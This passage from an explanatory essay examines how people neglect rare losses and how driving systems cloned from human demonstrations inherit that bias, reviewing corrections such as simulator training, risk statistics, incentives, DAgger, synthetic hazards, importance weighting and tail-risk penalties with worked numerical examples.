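If Centaur has learned to neglect rare losses, it might also neglect them outside the laboratory tasks. It predicted people's behavior better than Llama did in a familiar task with a new story, in a task with an extra option, and in logical reasoning, which the training data had left out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that judging such performance requires a close look at the training data. The main test, for instance, used new participants but experiments that were already in the training data.

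Horowitz and Plonsky expect that fine-tuning on tasks like theirs would make a model's choices more like people's. If Centaur played their first task by itself and showed the wave, avoiding the gamble most 11 to 20 rounds after a loss instead of in the very next round, the most likely explanation would be that it had copied people.

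## Corrections at each step, and what each leaves unrepaired

Engineers who want to keep a machine off the shortcut can change how the drivers learn about the risk, what goes into the recordings, or how the machine learns from the recordings. Most corrections change only one of these steps, so a company can spend heavily on the wrong step and still end up with a machine that takes the shortcut.

### Giving drivers more experience

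A driving simulator can show drivers the crashes they almost never see on the road. If it simulates crashes at their true rate, it helps only the drivers who have been lucky so far. After 3,000 simulated trips, a driver has probably seen a crash, but one who decides from 100 remembered trips still has a 90.5% chance of recalling none.

Trainers can instead raise the rate of crashes in the simulator. Suppose a driver has made 1,000 uneventful trips and then does 100 in the simulator, ten of which end in a crash. If simulated trips come to mind as easily as real ones, about 0.9% of the driver's memories are now crashes, and the chance that 100 recalled trips include no crash falls to 40%. After another 1,000 uneventful trips on the road, that chance rises to 62%, so the company would have to repeat the training. The effect could be weaker still if people mainly recall moments that resemble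 the present one, as Plonsky's pattern-seeking account suggests, because a simulator only partly resembles the road.

The same training would lead drivers to avoid a shortcut that is worth taking. If a crash costs 500, the shortcut gains half a unit per trip on average, but one crash among 100 recalled trips makes it look like an average loss of 4 per trip. So 60% of the newly trained drivers would avoid it.

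How the simulator presents the harm probably matters too. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues) analysed seven experiments in which 841 people lived through simulated disasters. People moved away from the affected region more after a single large disaster than after frequent small ones, although the overall risk was the same. One terrible simulated crash might change drivers' behaviour more than a series of scrapes that do as much harm in total, at least at first.

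### Warnings and statistics

Telling drivers the odds is cheaper, and it works best before they have much experience. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015) cites earlier research in which descriptions made people give rare events more weight, mostly when they had little experience to rely on.

Regular statistics can do harm by making people more willing to risk a rare, large loss. In their first experiment, Yechiam and colleagues had 89 students choose 200 times among buttons in two areas of a screen, with 130 buttons in each. Buttons in the safe area usually lost 2 pence, but lost 8 pence one time in 200. Buttons in the risky area usually lost 1 penny, but lost 200 pence one time in 200. The average losses were almost equal, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout. Some students saw only their own results, while others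 also saw, every second round, a summary of the latest results from all 130 buttons in each area. Students who got the summaries chose the risky area 34% more often.

About 48% of the summaries, each covering 130 buttons, would have included at least one loss of 200. Students took slightly less risk right after seeing such a summary, but two or more losses had no more effect than one. A summary with one loss still showed about 129 buttons on which the risky area had done better. Summaries had no effect in a control problem where the risky area lost more about half the time, so they don't make people take more risk in general.

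Two follow-ups with 163 students made the risky area harder to reach and gave summaries for that area only. In one, the risky area was also about 25% worse on average. Summaries still raised risky choices, by 22% and 16%. Each result was only marginally significant, but the effect was significant when Yechiam and colleagues pooled the two. A University of New South Wales article (UNSW, 2015) describes a similar experiment in which people chose 400 times among three villages, the safest of which paid the least. It concludes that disaster reporting may encourage people to live in riskier places.

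Suppose a company sends 130 drivers down the shortcut each day and publishes a daily bulletin. On 88% of days the bulletin will show 130 trips and no crashes. A monthly bulletin would cover about 3,900 trips and show about four crashes on average, with only a 2% chance of showing none. The company could also tell each driver that 250 trips a year carry a 22% chance of a crash. A crash is much more likely over these longer periods, which should make the risk harder to neglect, but Yechiam and colleagues did not test such messages.

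Warnings can also mislead engineers who use drivers' choices to estimate how much they want to avoid a crash. Drivers who receive a bulletin know the odds, so the engineers may assume that the drivers act on them. Engineers who make that assumption will again greatly underestimate how much drivers want to avoid a crash.

### Making the safe choice better on most days

If people go by what usually happens, a company can influence their choices by changing the usual outcome. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) reports a test of this in a game modelled on a pandemic. Groups of four people chose between neutrally labelled options for 60 rounds. The screen showed all the odds, and after each round they saw what every option had paid. One option stood for reckless behaviour and another for responsible behaviour. Some groups also had a third, which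 stood for a health app that usually saves time but occasionally sends its user into quarantine.

| Option | Usual result | Rare result | Average if no other player is reckless | Chosen without the app | Chosen with the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | +1 | −60 (2%) | −0.22 | 91% | 16% |
| Responsible | 0 | none | 0 | 9% | 22% |
| App | +2 | −19 (10%) | −0.10 | not offered | 62% |

If anyone in the group was reckless, the other two options also carried a 2% chance of losing 60, which made caution less worthwhile for everyone. Without the app, reckless choices rose with experience, from 85% in the first ten rounds to 93% in the last ten. The typical group's disaster rate was 1.48% per round without the app and 0.83% with it. In a second experiment, with more time to choose and three buttons in both versions, the app cut reckless choices from 74% to 14%.

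The app should not have attracted anyone who weighed the odds correctly and disliked risk, because the responsible option always has a better average outcome and less uncertainty. Plonsky and colleagues think people chose the app because they neglected the 10% chance of losing 19. The remedy relies on this same neglect of rare events to counter its effect, and leaves the bias as strong as before.

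Something similar worked in an Israeli nursing home in late 2020. Managers had repeatedly asked employees to use a contact-tracing app, but only about 19% used it on an average day. After managers let app users enter through a much shorter queue, average daily use rose to about 74% over the next four weeks. This was one workplace with no comparison group, and use had also jumped on two earlier days for unknown reasons.

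For the shortcut, the company could pay drivers 2 units each time they take the long way. The long way would then be worth 1 unit more than an uneventful shortcut trip, so even drivers who never think about crashes would choose it. The payment has to be large enough to reverse the usual ranking, because a smaller change can push people towards a worse option, as the tax on the moderately risky button did in the earlier experiment. A clone of these drivers would take the long way at this fork.

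But we would learn nothing about crashes from their choices, because a driver prefers the long way whenever 2 is greater than 1 − *C*/1000, which holds for any positive crash cost *C*. On any other dangerous road without a bonus, drivers will behave as they always have, and the recordings will show it. The bonus would also keep drivers off a shortcut whose crashes cost only 500, even though taking it would be better by half a unit per trip.

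### Asking the expert about the machine's own situations

A cloned policy that drifts off the road has no examples of how to get back. Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011, supplies them. Engineers train a policy on recordings of an expert driver and let it drive. They collect the situations it gets into, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the data cover the situations the policy reaches.

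This is expensive. It requires driving real hardware with an unfinished policy, and its theoretical guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025, *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*).

DAgger changes nothing at the fork, because if 90.5% of the drivers take the shortcut, about 90.5% of the new answers will say to take it. It does help with fog if the drivers handle fog sensibly, but it collects their answers about foggy mornings only after the machine has been out on one.

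Newer systems ask for help only when they predict trouble. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe a system called SAGE that computes a danger score as it drives:

$$F_t = \beta\,\hat{c}_t + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}_t$$

Here *ĉ* is the predicted probability of a safety violation, *σ̂* measures how uncertain the prediction is, and β sets the balance between them. When the score exceeds a threshold, an expert or a backup controller takes over, and SAGE trains on what the expert did. The threshold is lower in situations that the system's model predicts badly. Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on new routes in simulation, recorded scenarios from Waymo's data, simulated hidden pedestrians and a small ground robot. They report fewer safety violations than with other methods, and task performance comparable to strong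 baseline policies.

SAGE is better suited to sudden, visible hazards than to the shortcut. Even if it predicted the crash rate perfectly, *ĉ* would be only 0.001, and the road would be familiar after a few hundred trips. A threshold low enough to stop the car there would stop it almost everywhere. Even if an expert did take over, that driver might prefer the shortcut.

### Making hazards that nobody recorded

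Engineers can also invent the missing situations. ChauffeurNet, an early system, trained on recorded routes that its designers had distorted, sometimes to include made-up collisions, so that it could learn to recover. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to driving systems in which a planner proposes several routes and a separate scorer picks one. Good planners propose few routes that nearly break a rule, so the scorer gets few examples that show where the limits are.

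Li and colleagues shifted the human driver's route sideways towards the edge of the road, or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. They chose the forward shifts to produce one near miss, with half a metre to spare, and three collisions of increasing depth. A simulator then labelled each route by fixed rules. On a standard driving test scored out of 100, the added routes raised two systems' scores by 0.4 and 0.3 points, to 90.1 and 90.4. The gain is small, but the test consists mostly of ordinary driving, where knowing the limits better seldom matters.

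The labels come from rules, so the drivers' attitude to risk doesn't affect them. Nor does it affect the braking targets that Theodoridis and colleagues calculated from a formula. Invented hazards are therefore one of the few corrections that can teach a machine something the experts get wrong, provided the engineers know the right answer.

Judging whether the shortcut is the right choice requires knowing how bad a crash is and how often one happens. The test that Li and colleagues used gives a route a score of zero if it causes a collision. Suppose an uneventful shortcut trip scores 91 and the long way scores 90 because it is slower. If one shortcut trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, the shortcut averages 0.999 × 91, or about 90.9, which is still higher than the long way's 90. A crash lowers the score by only 91 points, and it would have to lower it by more than 1,000 for the long way to have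 the higher average.

### Oversampling and importance weights

Engineers often simulate rare hazards far more often than they happen, because waiting for them takes too long. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, explain the problem with the obvious approach, which is to run many ordinary trials and count the disasters. If the disaster's probability *p* is tiny, the count will most likely be zero. An estimate of zero is off by only *p* in absolute terms, but it misses the whole of the risk. To come within a fraction ε of the true probability, except for a chance δ of failure, a cautious bound on the number of trials is

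$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^{2}\,\delta}$$

With an error of at most 10% and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 2 million trips for the shortcut's risk of 1 in 1,000, and 2 billion for a risk of 1 in a million.

Suppose the simulator makes half of its trips crash. Each simulated trip *i* then needs a weight that corrects for the change, equal to its true probability divided by its probability in the simulator:

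$$w_i = \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}, \qquad \text{estimate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

where *x* is the result of the trip. A crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and an ordinary trip gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The expected result is 0.5 × 1.998 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.002 × (−4,999) = −4, as it should be. For the same precision about the crash rate, the bound falls from 2 million trips to about 2,000.

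Calculating the weights requires the true probability, which the engineers may not have. In a realistic simulator they would raise the crash rate indirectly, by making something like ice more common, and they would need to know how often the road really ices over. If they assumed crashes were ten times rarer than they are, the weighted average would be +0.5 and the shortcut would look worth taking. An engineer who estimated the probability from years of uneventful driving would underestimate it, because the drivers had been lucky.

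Weights of this kind also don't make rare events count for more in a clone's training. If engineers make half the training mornings foggy and then weight them back to their true frequency, the loss estimate is less noisy, but fog still counts for only a thousandth of the loss. To make fog count for more, engineers have to leave the weights out or multiply them by how much is at stake.

Leaving out the weights makes a policy overestimate the chance of fog. Suppose a camera image is ten times as likely on a foggy morning as on a clear one. If 1 morning in 1,000 is foggy, the chance that this one is foggy is about 1%, but in training data that are half fog it is 91%. A policy trained on those data will treat many hazy mornings as foggy and take the long way. Any choice of weights also magnifies the experts' errors along with their good decisions, so if the drivers mishandle fog, the clone is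 trained to mishandle it too.

Training a policy to avoid rare disasters is harder than estimating their probability. Lam and Meesena show that the usual step-by-step training can fail even with good weights if it starts from a risky decision. In their example, the algorithm either moved towards the answer very slowly or overshot it so far that it took a very long time to return. Starting from a safe decision fixed this. A policy cloned from drivers who take the shortcut would start training from a risky decision, but Lam and Meesena's analysis covers a particular class of problems and has not shown the same failure in cloned policies.

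### Penalising the worst trips

Some methods change the learner's objective. They build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's actions from the expert's, and the policy learns to make them harder to distinguish. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) compared 250 runs by GAIL policies with 250 by their experts on simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk or hop. The policies had more disastrous runs than the experts on most of the tasks, so the learner had added a danger that was not in the expert's behaviour.

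Their remedy adds a penalty for tail risk, the expected harm in the worst small fraction of outcomes:

$$\min_{\pi,\nu}\max_{D}\;\Big\{-H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]+\lambda\Big(\nu+\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(R-\nu)^{+}\big]\Big)\Big\}$$

The first three terms are GAIL's objective. *D* is the probability the discriminator gives that an action came from the policy π instead of the expert π_E, and *H* is the policy's entropy, which rewards it for varying its actions. In the last term, *R* is the total cost of a trip and (*R* − ν)⁺ is the amount by which it exceeds a cutoff ν. At the value of ν that minimizes the bracket, the bracket equals the average cost of the worst 1 − α of trips. Santara and colleagues set α to 0.9, so the penalty applied to the worst tenth of trips. They report that the resulting policies had lower tail risk than GAIL's.

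The experts in this study were neural networks trained on the true rewards, so they had no human bias to pass on. With real drivers, the weak point is *R*, because the costs come from the discriminator. Drivers take the shortcut on 90.5% of mornings, so a machine that always took the long way would be easy to tell from them, and its trips would count as costly. A wrecked car would also look unlike the recordings, so if the machine practises in a simulator that includes crashes, they will count as costly too. But the cost depends on how unusual a trip looks, not on the 5,000 units. If neither the recordings nor the simulator contains a crash, the penalty can't reflect one. Santara and colleagues used 18 to 240 expert trips per task, and even 240 trips on the shortcut have a 79% chance of containing no crash.

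Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the expert's own tail risk as a limit:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[C^{\pi}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_\alpha[C^{\pi}] \le \rho_\alpha[C^{\pi_E}]$$

*C* is the cost of a trip and ρ_α is the average over the worst share α of trips. The constraint guards against a learner that is more dangerous than the expert, which Lacotte and colleagues show can happen even when the learner's average behaviour closely matches the expert's. If the algorithm had the true costs, it would choose the long way, which is better both on average and in the worst trips. Because it doesn't have them, it looks for a policy that does as well as the expert under every cost function it considers, and a perfect copy of the expert always passes that test. If the expert always takes the shortcut, the worst tenth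 of trips lose 49 units on average, and a machine that loses as much on its own worst tenth satisfies the constraint.

### Adding a safety cost to imitation

Engineers can instead tell the learner directly what to avoid. Cao and colleagues assume that some of the demonstrations are unsafe, and they add a second term to the cloning loss:

$$L = \lVert \pi_\theta(y) - \pi_\beta(x)\rVert^{2} \;-\; \lambda \log p(\text{next state is safe})$$

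The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's. The second grows when the learner's action is likely to put the car in a state it can't recover from. Two other networks, trained on both successful and failed runs, estimate what each action leads to and which states are safe. In simulated races, the policy broke the limits less often and performed more consistently than a baseline without the safety term.

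The method needs failures to learn from, so a company that has deleted its crash recordings can't use it. It also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so it counts every state on a successful run as safe. Since 999 in 1,000 shortcut trips succeed, it would count the entrance to the shortcut as safe even if the recordings contained plenty of crashes.

Engineers who know the cost of a crash can put it in themselves. Let *s* be the probability that the policy takes the shortcut, and add the shortcut's average loss of 4 units per trip to the cloning loss:

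$$L(s) = -0.905\ln s - 0.095\ln(1-s) + 4s$$

The loss is lowest at *s* = 0.22, compared with 0.905 for the drivers. The imitation term still favours the drivers' habit, so a policy that samples from its probabilities takes the shortcut on 22% of mornings, while one that always takes the most probable action never does. If the engineers had used the cost inferred from the drivers' choices, at most 1,000, the added term would be zero or favour the shortcut, and *s* would not fall.

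### Treating human error as noise

Other methods try to work out what the demonstrators meant to do. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that each recorded action is an ideal action plus a random error. With their method, Counter-BC, the learner can adjust every recorded action within a set radius to find a simple policy that explains the adjusted data. In one experiment, people taught a robot arm to play air hockey and sometimes missed the puck. Robots learned better policies from data like these with Counter-BC than with existing methods.

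This works when errors scatter around the right action. If each driver's speed is off by about 2 miles per hour in a random direction, the average of 100 drivers is off by only about 0.2 miles per hour. If all of them drive 5 miles per hour too fast, the average is also 5 miles per hour too fast, however many drivers the engineers record. When 199 drivers roll through a junction and one stops, the simplest explanation is that everyone meant to roll and the one who stopped made a mistake.

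Sagheb and Losey similarly note that an earlier method, which copies the most common behaviour, fails when most of the data are not expert behaviour. Counter-BC assumes that all the demonstrators are trying to teach the same task. Drivers on a shortcut usually are, but most of them make the same mistake. Methods that model the demonstrator's beliefs can represent a shared mistake, but they have to learn it from tasks where the engineers already know the right answer.

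### The price of caution

A strong enough penalty will keep any machine off the shortcut, but also off roads worth taking. The table shows the shortcut's results for three sizes of crash loss, judged by all trips, by the worst tenth and by the worst hundredth. The long way always gives 0, so a machine takes the shortcut when the figure is positive.

| Cost of a crash | Average of all trips | Average of the worst 10% | Average of the worst 1% |
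|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.95 | +0.5 | −4 |
| 500 | +0.5 | −4 | −49 |
| 5,000 | −4 | −49 | −499 |

When a crash loses 5,000 units, all three measures give the right answer. When it loses 500, both tail measures reject a road that gains half a unit per trip on average. Even when a crash loses only 50, the equivalent of a scraped bumper, a machine that uses only the worst hundredth of outcomes still takes the long way.

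Lam and Meesena write the trade-off as *f* + γ*p*, where *f* is the average loss from everyday driving, *p* is the probability of disaster and γ sets how much the disaster counts. For the shortcut, the right γ is the loss from a crash, 5,000 units. If a cautious engineer set γ to 100,000, the machine would accept a detour that lost up to 100 units to avoid a risk with an average loss of 5. Hu and colleagues see the same problem in SAGE, where too high a danger score makes the car overly conservative.

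Caution is also hard to correct later because, as in the hot stove effect, a machine that avoids an option learns nothing more about it. Suppose the council resurfaces the shortcut and the crash rate drops to 1 in 10,000, which would make the shortcut worth half a unit per trip. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the old one, the company would need about 3,000 trips without a crash. If the road had not improved, that test would lose about 3,800 units on average, even if it stopped at the first crash.
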